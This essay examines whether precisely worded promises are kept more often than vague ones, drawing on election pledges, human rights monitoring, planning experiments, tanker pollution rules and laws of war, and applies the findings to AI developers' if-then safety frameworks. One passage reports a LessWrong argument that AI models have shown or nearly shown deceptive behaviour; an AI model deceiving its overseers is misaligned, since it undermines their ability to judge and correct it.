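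Selection can make precise terms look harmful even when they help. Suppose the choices in the example of the 100 developers are reversed, so that regulators impose precise terms on 80% of the reluctant developers and only 20% of the willing ones. The compliance rate is then 59% for precise promises and 84% for vague ones, a gap of −25 points, although precise terms would still raise average compliance by 5 points if everyone had them. The gap is the sum of an 8-point effect of wording on the developers with precise terms and a selection effect of −33 points.

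IMF loans may be a case where countries make a precise promise when it is hard to keep. The IMF's standard lending agreements all contain the same clause, which stops a country from drawing more money if it imposes new restrictions on current payments or tightens old ones. Yet in Simmons's data, borrowers were 34 percentage points more likely to have restrictions, even after she allowed for economic conditions. This is probably because countries turn to the IMF when they are short of foreign currency, which is also when they are most tempted to ration it.

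This case is only suggestive, because the data record whether a country used IMF credit, not whether it broke the clause. A country could keep its old restrictions without breaking the clause, and Simmons found in the archives that the IMF often temporarily approved restrictions alongside a loan. Still, the high rate among borrowers doesn't prove that exact clauses backfire, because that conclusion ignores why those countries had to accept the clause.

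When parties write their own promises, comparing precise promises with vague ones probably overstates the benefit of precision. The comparison probably understates it when a lender, buyer or regulator writes exact terms for the parties it trusts least.

### Separating wording from willingness

Assigning the wording at random is the cleanest solution. If a coin toss decides which developers get precise terms, both groups will contain about the same mix of willing and reluctant developers. C and V are then equal apart from chance, so the observed gap is the effect of wording, which would be close to 5 points in the example. Researchers can do this with small promises and contracts, but no government would agree to randomize the wording of its treaties.

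Another approach is to compare promises by the same party. If one company makes ten precise promises and ten vague ones in the same year, its general honesty and competence are the same for both sets. But the company may be precise about things it finds easy and vague about the rest. Following a single promise before and after the company rewrites it helps, but companies often rewrite a promise because their plans have changed, which could also explain any change in conduct.

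Sometimes an outsider changes the wording for everyone, as when a legislature replaces a general duty with an exact rule. Selection is then less of a problem because the parties don't choose the wording. But other things may change at the same time. In Montana, for example, the strictness of the rule and the mix of drivers may also have changed. A good study of this kind needs a comparison group that kept the old wording over the same period, and the new wording should require the same conduct as the old.

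Elections are a different kind of outside change, because they can replace the people responsible for a promise while the promise stays the same. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a government's shift to the left or right affected whether the country complied with its commitments to open its capital markets. The new leaders had inherited a promise they might never have made themselves. AI developers can change leadership too, and the sincere intentions of the executives who wrote a framework may be a poor guide to what their successors will do.

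## Does vague wording hide broken promises?

Even if researchers eliminated selection by assigning precise or vague wording at random, they would still have to find out who kept their promises. If they catch a larger share of the breaches of precise promises than of vague ones, precise promises will look worse by comparison than they really are.

### What happens when observers miss breaches

Let b be the share of promises that their makers break, and d the share of those breaches that observers detect. If observers count a promise as kept unless they detect a breach, then:

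measured compliance = 1 − b × d

Suppose AI developers break 40% of their promises, whether precise or vague. Suppose also that observers detect 90% of broken precise promises but only 30% of broken vague ones. Out of 100 promises of each kind, they would record 36 precise promises and 12 vague ones as broken. Measured compliance would be 64% for precise promises and 88% for vague ones, although developers kept 60% of each.

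Precise promises can appear to be kept less often than vague ones even when precise wording reduces breaches. If exact wording halved the breach rate from 40% to 20%, observers would record 18 breaches per 100 promises, and measured compliance would be 82%, compared with 88% for vague promises. The breach rate would have to fall to about 13% for measured compliance to be equal, because observers are three times as likely to notice when a developer breaks a precise promise.

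If researchers knew d, the share of breaches they detect, they could correct the undercount by dividing the recorded breaches by d. But they can't count the breaches they miss, so they usually have to guess d. If they record 12% of vague promises as broken, the true figure is 20% when they detect three fifths of breaches and 60% when they detect one fifth.

### Why observers miss breaches

Sometimes nobody has agreed on what would count as breaking a promise. In *Assessing party manifestos more objectively* (2021), RSA, a British charity, considers a pledge to make the UK carbon neutral by 2050. The pledge has a date, but RSA marks it as not measurable without a detailed definition of carbon neutrality.

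In other cases the wording is clear, but outsiders can't see whether the commitment is kept. Governments that torture prisoners usually hide it, and defining torture more precisely doesn't give inspectors access to the prisons.

A scorer can also notice a shortfall and still count the promise as kept. Suppose a party promises to cut a tax from 25% to 20% but cuts it only to 23%. Researchers who study election promises call this partial fulfilment, and they often count it together with full fulfilment, so the total doesn't show the shortfall. If the party had promised only to lower the tax, the same cut would have fulfilled the promise completely.

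Better wording supplies a missing test, but hidden conduct calls for inspection, and lenient scoring calls for a stricter scoring rule.

### When silence counts as failure

Some scorers make the opposite mistake and treat a promise as broken unless its maker has published proof of keeping it, which is a particular risk when outsiders score AI companies from public documents. If f is the share of kept promises that scorers wrongly record as broken, the formula becomes:

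measured compliance = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f

Suppose the developers in the example published proof for 50 of the 60 precise promises they kept, but for only 20 of the 60 vague ones. A scorer who demands proof catches every breach, so d is 100%, but also marks the kept promises that lack proof as broken. Measured compliance is then 50% for the precise promises and 20% for the vague ones, so the precise ones rank higher. A scorer who gives developers the benefit of the doubt would rank the vague ones higher for the same conduct.

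Silence is a breach if the promise was to publish something, but otherwise it is weak evidence of one. The countries that failed to report their consumption of restricted chemicals under the Montreal Protocol broke their duty to report, but this didn't show that they had consumed more than they were allowed.

### What election researchers leave out

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. It reports that parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, although most people think politicians don't try to keep their promises. *Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) puts the overall rate at 61%. The rate was 86% in Britain, where one party usually governs alone, and 57% in the Netherlands, where parties share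 power in coalitions.

These rates cover only testable promises. The researchers defined a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome, where observers can clearly determine whether it happened. They accepted soft verbs such as "we support" if the action was testable, but left out firm-sounding statements such as "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families". We can therefore learn little from the 61% about how often parties keep vague promises.

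Thomson and colleagues (2016), in a manuscript of the article based on slightly less data, describe two checks on the scoring. In one, nine researchers separately looked for pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto. Between them, they marked 99 statements as pledges, but pairs of researchers agreed on only 74% of these on average. In the other, seven researchers judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, and pairs agreed 93% of the time. All seven used the same file of evidence, which must have helped. Still, researchers agreed less often on what counted as a testable promise than on whether a party had kept one.

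The manuscript also shows that how often parties keep their pledges depends heavily on what they promise. Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of their pledges to leave something unchanged, compared with 56% of their other pledges.

In a doctoral thesis, Mueller argues that voters and scholars disagree about promise-keeping partly because they define pledges differently. If voters also count the vague assurances that scholars discard, each group could be right about the promises it has in mind.

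There is some evidence that the choice of definition matters less than this suggests. Naurin (2014) applied three common definitions of a pledge to Sweden and found that fulfilment results did not differ significantly. However, Swedish parties make fairly specific promises. *Specifika och vaga vallöften 1991–2014* (2019), a fact sheet from the Swedish election research programme, reports that 74% of 5,738 pledges could be fulfilled in only one way, such as a promise to raise child benefit. The rest left several options, such as a promise to improve young people's chances of finding work. If parties kept these vaguer pledges 20 percentage points less often, including them would lower the overall rate by only about 5 points. Vaguer pledges are also easier to score as fulfilled, because any of several actions could count.

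Schneider and Thomson also tested directly whether vague wording protects politicians from blame. In 2024 they ran an online experiment with 4,277 American adults, who first gave their views on tax breaks for large companies. They then read about an invented candidate from their own party. Some, chosen at random, read a clear promise to take their side on the tax breaks, and others read only that he supported tax policies that would help the economy grow. Participants later learned how he had voted on a bill to introduce new tax breaks.

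When the politician voted against participants' wishes, those who had read the clear promise rated his likeability at 4.36 out of 10, compared with 4.89 for those who had read the vague statement. They also gave him a lower score for keeping his campaign promises, 3.98 compared with 5.03. When he voted as participants wished, both groups liked him about equally, at roughly 6.75. So vague wording reduced the drop in likeability after an unwelcome vote by about a fifth.

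Readers were randomly assigned a statement, so the wording caused these differences. But the vague statement didn't commit the candidate to either vote, so strictly speaking he broke no promise. The experiment shows that vague wording reduces blame for the same act, which is slightly different from hiding a broken promise.

Schneider and Thomson also measured how vague the language was in 293 party programmes from six English-speaking countries. Parties wrote more vaguely when their country's economy was more open to the world. In a separate analysis of 12 countries, governing parties in more open economies kept fewer of their testable pledges. Vague promises may therefore be most common where parties are most likely to break them, which would make broken promises even harder to detect.

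### Monitors who become stricter

Detection can also change over time. Scholars usually measure torture, political killings and similar abuses by scoring the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. The average score barely changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments' behaviour did improve but stricter monitoring hid the improvement.

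Suppose half of all governments torture prisoners and monitors catch 40% of those governments. The monitors will report torture in 20% of countries. If only a quarter of governments later use torture, but monitors now catch 80% of them, the reported figure will still be 20%.

Fariss gives three reasons for the stricter reports. Monitors collect more information than they used to, have access to more places, and classify more acts as abuse. Amnesty didn't document the disappearances of opposition members in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been carrying them out since the 1960s. The European Court of Human Rights wrote in 1999 that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously considered less serious. After such a change, a government can behave as before and get a worse score.

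Fariss's statistical model treats a government's respect for human rights as a hidden quantity that affects every available record of abuse. Earlier models assumed that a given level of abuse would always produce the same score. Fariss lets that relationship change from year to year for scores based on the annual reports, but keeps it fixed for records of genocide and other mass killings, because researchers update those records when new evidence emerges. His estimates cover 1949 to 2010 and show that human rights improved.

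His correction also reverses a finding about the UN Convention Against Torture. Earlier studies had found that countries that ratified it were more abusive than those that hadn't, but in his estimates ratification is associated with better behaviour. Countries joined over time, so the years after they ratified tended to be years of stricter monitoring, which made their records look worse. The new result doesn't establish that ratification improved behaviour, because governments that already respected rights may have been more willing to ratify.

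David Cingranelli, who helped to create one of the older sets of scores, and Mikhail Filippov dispute both the improvement and the claim that standards changed. Fariss replied in an appendix that they had offered little evidence for either position. The weakest point in his method seems to be its use of mass killings as a fixed point of comparison. If massacres became rarer while beatings in police cells stayed just as common, the difference could wrongly appear in his model as stricter monitoring. Monitors plausibly did become stricter, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison with mass killings.

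A similar problem could affect any study that compares old promises with new ones. If companies word their promises more precisely each year while outsiders check them more closely, the newer, more precise promises will seem to be broken more often.

### How to code a promise that nobody can judge

A study of compliance should treat "cannot be judged" as a result of its own. Otherwise the scorer has to call such promises kept, call them broken or leave them out, and each choice can bias the comparison. For the 200 promises in the example, the full results would look like this:

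| | Precise promises | Vague promises |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the developer kept it | 50 | 20 |
| Evidence that the developer broke it | 36 | 12 |
| Cannot be judged | 14 | 68 |
| Compliance if all unjudged promises were broken | 50% | 20% |
| Compliance if all unjudged promises were kept | 64% | 88% |
| Compliance among judged promises only | 58% | 63% |

The true rate of 60% lies within both ranges, but the range for vague promises is too wide to tell which kind developers kept more often.

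Leaving out the unjudged promises gives roughly the right compliance rate here only because kept and broken promises were about equally likely to leave evidence. But companies tend to publicize their successes. If the developers had published proof for 40 of the vague promises they kept instead of 20, compliance among the judged vague promises would have been 77%.

Scorers should write down what would count as keeping each promise before they look at anyone's conduct, and use the same test for every year. Partly kept promises and promises that aren't due yet, such as carbon neutrality by 2050, each need their own category. When scorers can't judge a promise, they should record why, because the reason determines what to do next.

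If promises can't be judged because outsiders lack access to inside information, an audit of a random sample can help. Suppose auditors get that information for 17 of the 68 unjudged vague promises and find that developers kept ten. The same proportion of all 68 would be 40. Adding the 20 promises known to be kept gives the true rate of 60%. An estimate from such a small sample would be rough, but much better than a range from 20% to 88%.

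An audit can't settle cases where nobody agrees on what the promise required. The best a researcher can do in those cases is report the compliance rate under both a lenient test and a strict one.

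## What do experiments on plans, goals and contracts show?

Researchers can avoid both selection and missed breaches by randomly assigning people different wordings and recording what everyone does. Any difference in conduct, apart from chance, comes from the wording or from something else the researchers changed along with it. Psychologists and economists have often run such experiments on individuals with small tasks, such as getting a vaccination or typing in data.

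### If-then plans

People often fail to do what they sincerely intend. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes a review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which the strength of people's intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variation in their behaviour. In another review, of 47 experiments, a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

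An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", and it is supposed to narrow this gap. Someone who wants to eat less sugar might decide, "If the waiter offers dessert, I will order coffee." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan creates a strong mental link between a cue and a response. When the waiter arrives, the response comes to mind more or less automatically, and the diner doesn't have to remember the goal or decide again. According to *Weakness of the will* (2014), it doesn't seem to matter whether people chose the goal themselves or adopted one an experimenter gave them.

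*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants, that compared people who had a plan with people who had only a goal. The average effect was d = 0.65, where d is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. The average person with a plan therefore did better than about 74% of the people with only a goal. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the review to 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 on people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated. These last comparisons are less secure than the main result because they are between studies that may also differ in other ways.

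The averages are probably too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and a small study has to find a large effect to be striking. Many early studies were small, lost track of many participants, and relied on what the rest said they had done. In some, a researcher asked for the plan in person or by telephone, so participants may have acted because of social pressure.

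### Flu shots and gym visits

Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, avoided most of these problems. In 2009 they sent reminders about free workplace flu clinics to 3,272 employees of an American utility company who were 50 or older or had a chronic illness. Every reminder listed the times and places. Some, chosen at random, also had a space for employees to write the date they planned to go, and others had a space for the date and time. Clinic records showed who came. Nobody collected the plans, so employees had no reason to fear being held to them.

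| Reminder | Share vaccinated | Adjusted difference from no prompt (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 33.1% | – | – |
| Prompt for a date | 35.6% | 1.5 | −3.0 to 6.1 |
| Prompt for a date and time | 37.1% | 4.2 | 0.5 to 7.8 |

The adjusted figures allow for differences between employees and workplaces. A gain of four percentage points is useful for a few extra lines of print, but it corresponds to a d of only about 0.1. A d of 0.65 would have raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 58%. Part of the shortfall arises because employees were only mailed a prompt to plan, and many may have thrown the letter away without making one.

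The trial is decent evidence that an exact plan beats no plan, but weak evidence that it beats a looser one. Milkman and colleagues write that vaccination rates rose with the specificity of the prompt, but the results for the two prompts in the table differ by less than three points, well within what chance could produce. The prompts also went to different sets of workplaces. The date-only prompt made sense only where the clinic was open on several days. At those workplaces, the date-and-time prompt added between 1.7 and 4.3 points, depending on the calculation, which could also be chance. Its larger effect, 7.9 to 9.5 points, was at workplaces with a one-day clinic.

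Milkman and colleagues hadn't predicted the difference between workplaces, but it makes sense, because an employee who forgets a one-day clinic can't go the next day instead, as someone who forgets a gym session can. A 2016 trial with 877 members of a private gym fits this explanation. A randomly chosen half marked the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and could have the sessions sent to their online calendars. The other half marked when they had exercised over the previous two weeks. The planners then made 2.3 visits on average and the others 2.6. After adjustment for earlier visits and other differences, the data ruled out an increase from planning of more than about 2%.

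The planners took the exercise seriously, and their plans predicted their behaviour. They were 21 percentage points more likely to turn up on a day they had marked than on one they hadn't. But they had marked the days when they were likely to go anyway, and they went no more often than the comparison group. They were also far too optimistic, planning seven visits on average. Precise safety promises could likewise predict what AI developers do without changing it.

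The evidence on deadlines has also weakened. A much-cited 2002 experiment suggested that people procrastinate less when someone else sets them evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025) and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance.

### Specific targets

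Since the 1960s, psychologists have also compared specific targets with the instruction to "do your best". People with a specific and difficult target usually achieve more, probably because people told to do their best can be satisfied with almost any result. This is one of the better-established findings in the psychology of work, but it gives little support to the idea that precision alone makes people do more. The targets in these comparisons are usually difficult as well as specific, and a specific target that is easy to reach doesn't bring the same benefit.

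Targets also lead people to concentrate on whatever is counted and neglect the rest of the job. For example, a software team with a target of closing fifty bug reports a week may pick the fifty easiest. People who narrowly miss a target are more likely to overstate what they achieved.

Exact instructions can also help by telling people what to do. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether someone would review the work. People with detailed instructions performed better than those with a vague standard, although the researchers had expected detailed instructions combined with a review to improve compliance but harm performance. They attribute the result to the task, because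 editors need to know what kind of editing someone wants. Chayes and Chayes thought honest misunderstanding of this kind lay behind many broken treaties, and clearer wording does seem to reduce it.

### When exact contracts backfire

The main evidence that precision can do harm comes from nine experiments by Chou, Halevy and colleagues (2017), in *The Goldilocks Contract*. Many of the participants were online workers who agreed to a short contract and then did a small job. In one experiment, Chipman (2017) reports, some workers read that they should work on a data entry page for "exactly 4.5 min" and concentrate throughout, while others read that they should work for "around 4.5 min". Across the experiments, workers with more general contracts spent longer on their tasks, had more original ideas, cooperated more and were more likely to return to the same employer.

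Chou and her colleagues think general wording leaves people feeling freer, which makes them more interested in the work for its own sake. *More direction but less freedom* (2024) provides some support for the claim about freedom. In an online experiment with 121 students, rules for a task gave them a stronger sense of direction (d = 0.55) but a weaker sense of freedom (d = 0.78), while the effects of examples were small enough to be due to chance.

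General wording helped only when the contract still gave workers enough structure to know what to do, and only in clauses that control behaviour, not in technical clauses that coordinate the work. Briggs (2017), in *Ask Less, Get More*, notes that people with general contracts also worked longer than people with no contract at all. In Chipman's article, Halevy warns that the summary "specificity hurts" is "completely wrong".

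The experiments mostly measured what people gave beyond the contract, such as extra time and ideas, so they are less informative about compliance than they may seem. A worker who is told to work for "around" four and a half minutes and stays for six has put in more effort, but hasn't complied any better than one who is told "exactly" and stops on time. The exact version of the clause was also more demanding, since it required workers to concentrate throughout, so the precision of the number may not explain the whole difference.

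Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest support comes from an overlapping team. In *The Relational Costs of Complete Contracts*, Chou, Halevy and Murnighan (2013) found in three studies that contracts with more clauses and more specific language reduced trust and cooperation. The editing experiment suggests the opposite effect on performance, though editing needs more guidance than data entry. It seems safest to treat the harm from exact wording as plausible for creative or cooperative work and unproven elsewhere.

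Economists have run related experiments in which pairs of people make agreements and then trade or play a game for money. Brandts and Charness found that buyers and sellers both earned more under rigid contracts when they couldn't communicate, but that flexible contracts did better when they could, because talking let them resolve disagreements that flexible terms would otherwise have caused. A public promise by an AI developer is closer to the case without communication, because most of the people relying on it can't talk to the company and agree on what "appropriate" means.

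The experiment in Kessler and Leider's *Norms and Contracting* (2012) comes closest to testing voluntary promises. Participants could make simple contracts before playing one of four games. In every game, the most effective contract included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the action that was best for the pair. Kessler and Leider argue that an agreement sets a norm and that people dislike departing from it. So a definite promise can work without a penalty for breaking it, at least between two people who have just made it to each other.

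Another of these experiments shows that results can mislead when people choose their own wording. In *Building an Equilibrium*, some pairs agreed on broad principles for dealing with each other and others on specific rules, and then conditions changed in a way they hadn't foreseen. The pairs with principles did better. But when the researchers nudged more pairs into stating principles, long-run performance didn't improve. The nudge helped pairs agree on quality straight after the change, but they still disagreed about the price. Much of the vaguer wording's apparent advantage probably came from the pairs that chose it.

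### From flu shots to AI models

The if-then commitments in frontier safety frameworks look a lot like implementation intentions. Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives an example. The "if", or tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this should not release the model, or even keep it.

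Part of the planning research applies to company commitments too. A company that has named a trigger and a response in advance doesn't have to invent a policy in the middle of a product launch, and it knows what to prepare for. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards in time. This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how many people it would have hired under a vaguer policy, but the mechanism is believable. Karnofsky notes in the same essay that Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2024, listed danger levels and possible safeguards without matching the safeguards to the levels, so in the planning studies' terms it had an "if" but no definite "then". Google planned to match them in a later version.

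The cue is a bigger problem. A flu clinic opens at a known hour, so the employee only has to notice the time. Nobody can observe a dangerous capability so directly. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but that is out of the question. Developers mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may not have reached it, because it may have memorised similar questions. A model that seems safe may also become dangerous once someone prompts it differently or trains it further. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when tests show a model getting close. That helps, but somebody at the company still has to judge what counts as close.

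*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or nearly done it, so companies should pause now. A company that had made such a promise could have spent months disputing the words "looked like" and "nearly".

A prepared response can also be the wrong one. Bieleke and colleagues (2018), in *More than planned*, had people sort objects after making an if-then plan. The plan helped when the planned response was right, but hindered them when a similar situation required a different one. A framework written around weapons advice might likewise distract a safety team from another, unforeseen danger. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured how quickly and accurately people sorted objects, while a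 company has time to reconsider.

The analogy is weakest on motive. The flu shot was free and protected the person who got it, and the planning prompt could help employees who wanted one but would otherwise have forgotten or put it off. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire is unlikely to forget its commitment, but keeping it means waiting when it has a product ready to sell and perhaps a rival about to launch. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among highly motivated people, which suggests that a plan mainly helps someone who already wants to act. The planning studies therefore give little reason to expect exact wording to sway a reluctant developer. If it does, the more likely reason is that the developer fears being caught and penalized.

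## Are precise treaty obligations kept more often?

Researchers studying treaties have to compare obligations that governments have already written. The best-known comparisons mostly measure whether a rule is legally binding, how much it demands, or how easily outsiders can see a breach. Any of these is easily mistaken for precision.

### Two rules for oil tankers

The closest comparison comes from oil pollution at sea. In the early 1950s, after a tanker delivered its cargo, it filled some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo had stuck to the tank walls, and the captain dumped the oily water before reaching the next port. According to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, an average tanker dumped 400 tons of oil per voyage. The world's tankers together dumped a million tons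 or more each year.

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits how much oil a tanker may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may release only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, it may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on each ballast voyage. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the voyage limit is less than 7 tons.

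The treaty also requires tankers to carry certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 need one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated ballast tanks, and later ones need both.

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same years, so differences in membership can't explain the gap. Undetected breaches can't easily explain it either, because hidden dumping would make compliance with the discharge limits look higher than it was.

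The shipping industry kept the equipment rule better than the discharge limits, even though it preferred the limits. Oil companies had helped to propose the limits, while most shipping countries objected to the equipment rule, which required separate ballast tanks. These tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the leftover oil could save $17,000 per voyage, but much of that saving would go to the cargo's owner, so an independent operator carrying someone else's oil had less reason to do it.

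Mitchell attributes the gap to how the treaty detected, punished and prevented breaches. Inspectors could check whether a tanker had the right equipment, both during construction and in any port. An owner who wanted to leave out the separate tanks needed a shipyard to agree, and probably an insurer too. A port could detain a ship that lacked the equipment, and the ship would earn nothing while detained. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) writes that the rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

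Discharges were much harder to police. Aircraft and naval patrols had to catch a ship discharging oil, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. Countries with large shipping industries had little interest in regulating them. The limit on total discharge was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its leftover oil on the way. But that check depended on inspectors in oil-exporting countries, which presumably cared less about discharged oil than the countries where it washed ashore.

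The coastal limit also shows that a number isn't always easier to check than a description. "No visible traces" sounds looser than "60 litres per mile", but a patrol pilot can see an oily sheen on the water and can hardly tell whether a ship is releasing 50 litres per mile or 70.

Ships kept breaking discharge rules long after these limits took effect. GAO's *Marine Pollution*, from the US Congress's audit office, reports almost 2,400 confirmed cases from 1993 to 1998 of foreign-registered ships illegally discharging oil, garbage or other harmful substances into US coastal waters. The OECD cites an estimate that ships illegally release over eight times as much oil each year in routine operations as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989. Both figures include ships other than tankers, so neither measures how often tankers complied with MARPOL's limits.

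Both rules in Mitchell's comparison were precise, so it doesn't measure how much precision helps. It does show that an exact number is not enough to secure compliance. The equipment rule was easier to inspect and carried a more immediate penalty, and an owner had to decide about equipment only once, while a captain could dump oil on every voyage. With only two rules to compare, we can't tell how much each of these advantages contributed.

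### Clear and unclear breaches in war

The enforcement account of treaties suggests that wording matters because it affects whether anyone punishes a breach. In war, the punishment often comes from the enemy, who can respond in kind. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) finds that this reciprocity is stronger when both warring states have ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a 2009 book draft, also tests whether the clarity of a breach matters.

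The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his assistants searched histories and news reports for violations, graded how serious and how frequent they were, and sorted the cases into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases for which they had evidence, 41% were rated full, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

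They also graded how clearly a state's acts broke the treaty, from no violation to a definite legal violation. This grade is different from the precision of the text. Shooting prisoners clearly breaks even a loosely worded duty to treat them humanely, and lawyers can still argue about whether an act falls under a very exact rule.

Clear violations drew a stronger response than legally doubtful ones when at least one of the two states had not ratified the treaty, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Clarity made no such difference when both had ratified. This may be because two states that have publicly accepted the same limits already expect each other to respond to breaches, whereas without that understanding only a flagrant act calls for retaliation.

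The simpler explanation is a shortage of data. Only ten cases where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty involved violations of disputed legal status, and in all ten both sides complied fully or to a high degree, so Morrow advises putting little weight on the result. He also tried a second statistical method, because each side's conduct affects the other's, which can make retaliation look stronger than it is. The results confirmed that states retaliate but suggested that clarity might not strengthen retaliation at all.

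Morrow and Jo's *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War* nevertheless describes treaty law as strengthening reciprocity by clarifying which acts are violations. One pattern in the draft fits this: among cases with violations, 84% were clear breaches when both states had ratified the treaty, compared with just under half when neither had. Aerial bombing may explain some of this difference, since no treaty on it ever came into force and all those cases are therefore in the second group. Even if treaties make breaches easier to recognize, they do not necessarily make them rarer.

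We can't learn much by comparing compliance in cases where violations are legally clear with compliance in cases where they are doubtful. Compliance is better in the doubtful cases, but largely because massive atrocities are rarely ambiguous. A reader who took the figures at face value could wrongly conclude that clear law makes armies behave worse.

The evidence on ratification, which is a matter of legal status, is stronger than the evidence on clarity. When both states had ratified, each responded 28% to 162% more strongly to the other's conduct, depending on the comparison. Democracies committed fewer violations when they had ratified, but ratification by itself made no real difference to how often other governments committed them.

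But states choose whether to ratify, and Morrow interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. As with Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, some of the difference may therefore reflect the kind of government that joins. States can also attach reservations, which are statements that they don't accept part of a treaty or interpret it in a particular way. Non-democracies that did so committed somewhat more violations than those that didn't. This is slight evidence that governments planning not to comply fully adjust the terms in advance.

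The biggest differences were between issues. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians, a gap of about one level on the four-level scale. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can't use poison gas unless commanders hand it out, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. The tanker rules differed in a similar way, because building a ship without the required tanks took the cooperation of several parties, while a captain could dump oil on his own authority. Aerial bombing, the issue without a treaty in force, ranked fourth of eight for compliance, ahead of prisoners, civilians and the wounded, which all had treaties.

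Unclear limits did cause trouble in some cases. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, lists a lack of clarity about what restraint means among the difficulties in the treatment of prisoners in the two world wars. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, accepts that unclear rules can make cooperation break down, but adds that they are difficult to make precise in advance.

### Demanding rules and binding rules

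Studies of environmental treaties cover more agreements but measure them more roughly. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two databases built from case studies and expert judgments. A "regime" here is a treaty plus the rules and bodies that have developed around it. The larger database covers 23 regimes, including those on whaling, the ozone layer and the pollution of the Rhine. It divides them into 92 parts. Two experts rated most parts, which produced 172 sets of ratings.

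They then calculated how strongly various features were associated with compliance, controlling for other influences one at a time, such as how well governments understood the problem and how far their interests conflicted. They measured each association on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Feature of the regime | Association with compliance | Association with the regime's contribution to improving the problem |
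|---|---|---|
| Deep and dense rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Managerial approach instead of enforcement | 0.04 | −0.08 |

The result for deep and dense rules held up in every version of the analysis, but such rules aren't necessarily precise. Depth usually means how much a rule demands, and density suggests how much the rules cover. A dense body of rules will often contain exact ones, but it can also contain many vague ones. Breitmeier and colleagues have no separate measure of precision, so the 0.40 can't be attributed to exact wording. They also suggest that avoiding very shallow rules matters more than having the deepest ones.

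The direction of cause is also uncertain. Rules can become deeper and denser as a regime matures, and governments may agree to add demanding rules once they are already complying well. Expert ratings could also exaggerate the link, because an expert who thinks a regime is a success may rate both its rules and its members' conduct highly.

Comparing each regime with itself at an earlier stage controls for some of the differences between regimes. Breitmeier and colleagues used rule depth and four other factors to predict how compliance would change from one period to the next. Their model correctly predicted 80% of the increases in compliance, but only 41% of the increases it predicted took place. It failed completely to predict declines. Since several factors could change together, even the correct predictions don't isolate the effect of the rules.

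The finding for legally binding rules is more useful because it separates the rules' legal status from their content. Members complied about equally well whether or not the rules were binding, but binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments may be more reluctant to accept binding commitments as the rules become more demanding, although they found only weak support for this in their data. High compliance was also associated with smaller contributions, as one would expect if some of the best-kept rules required little.

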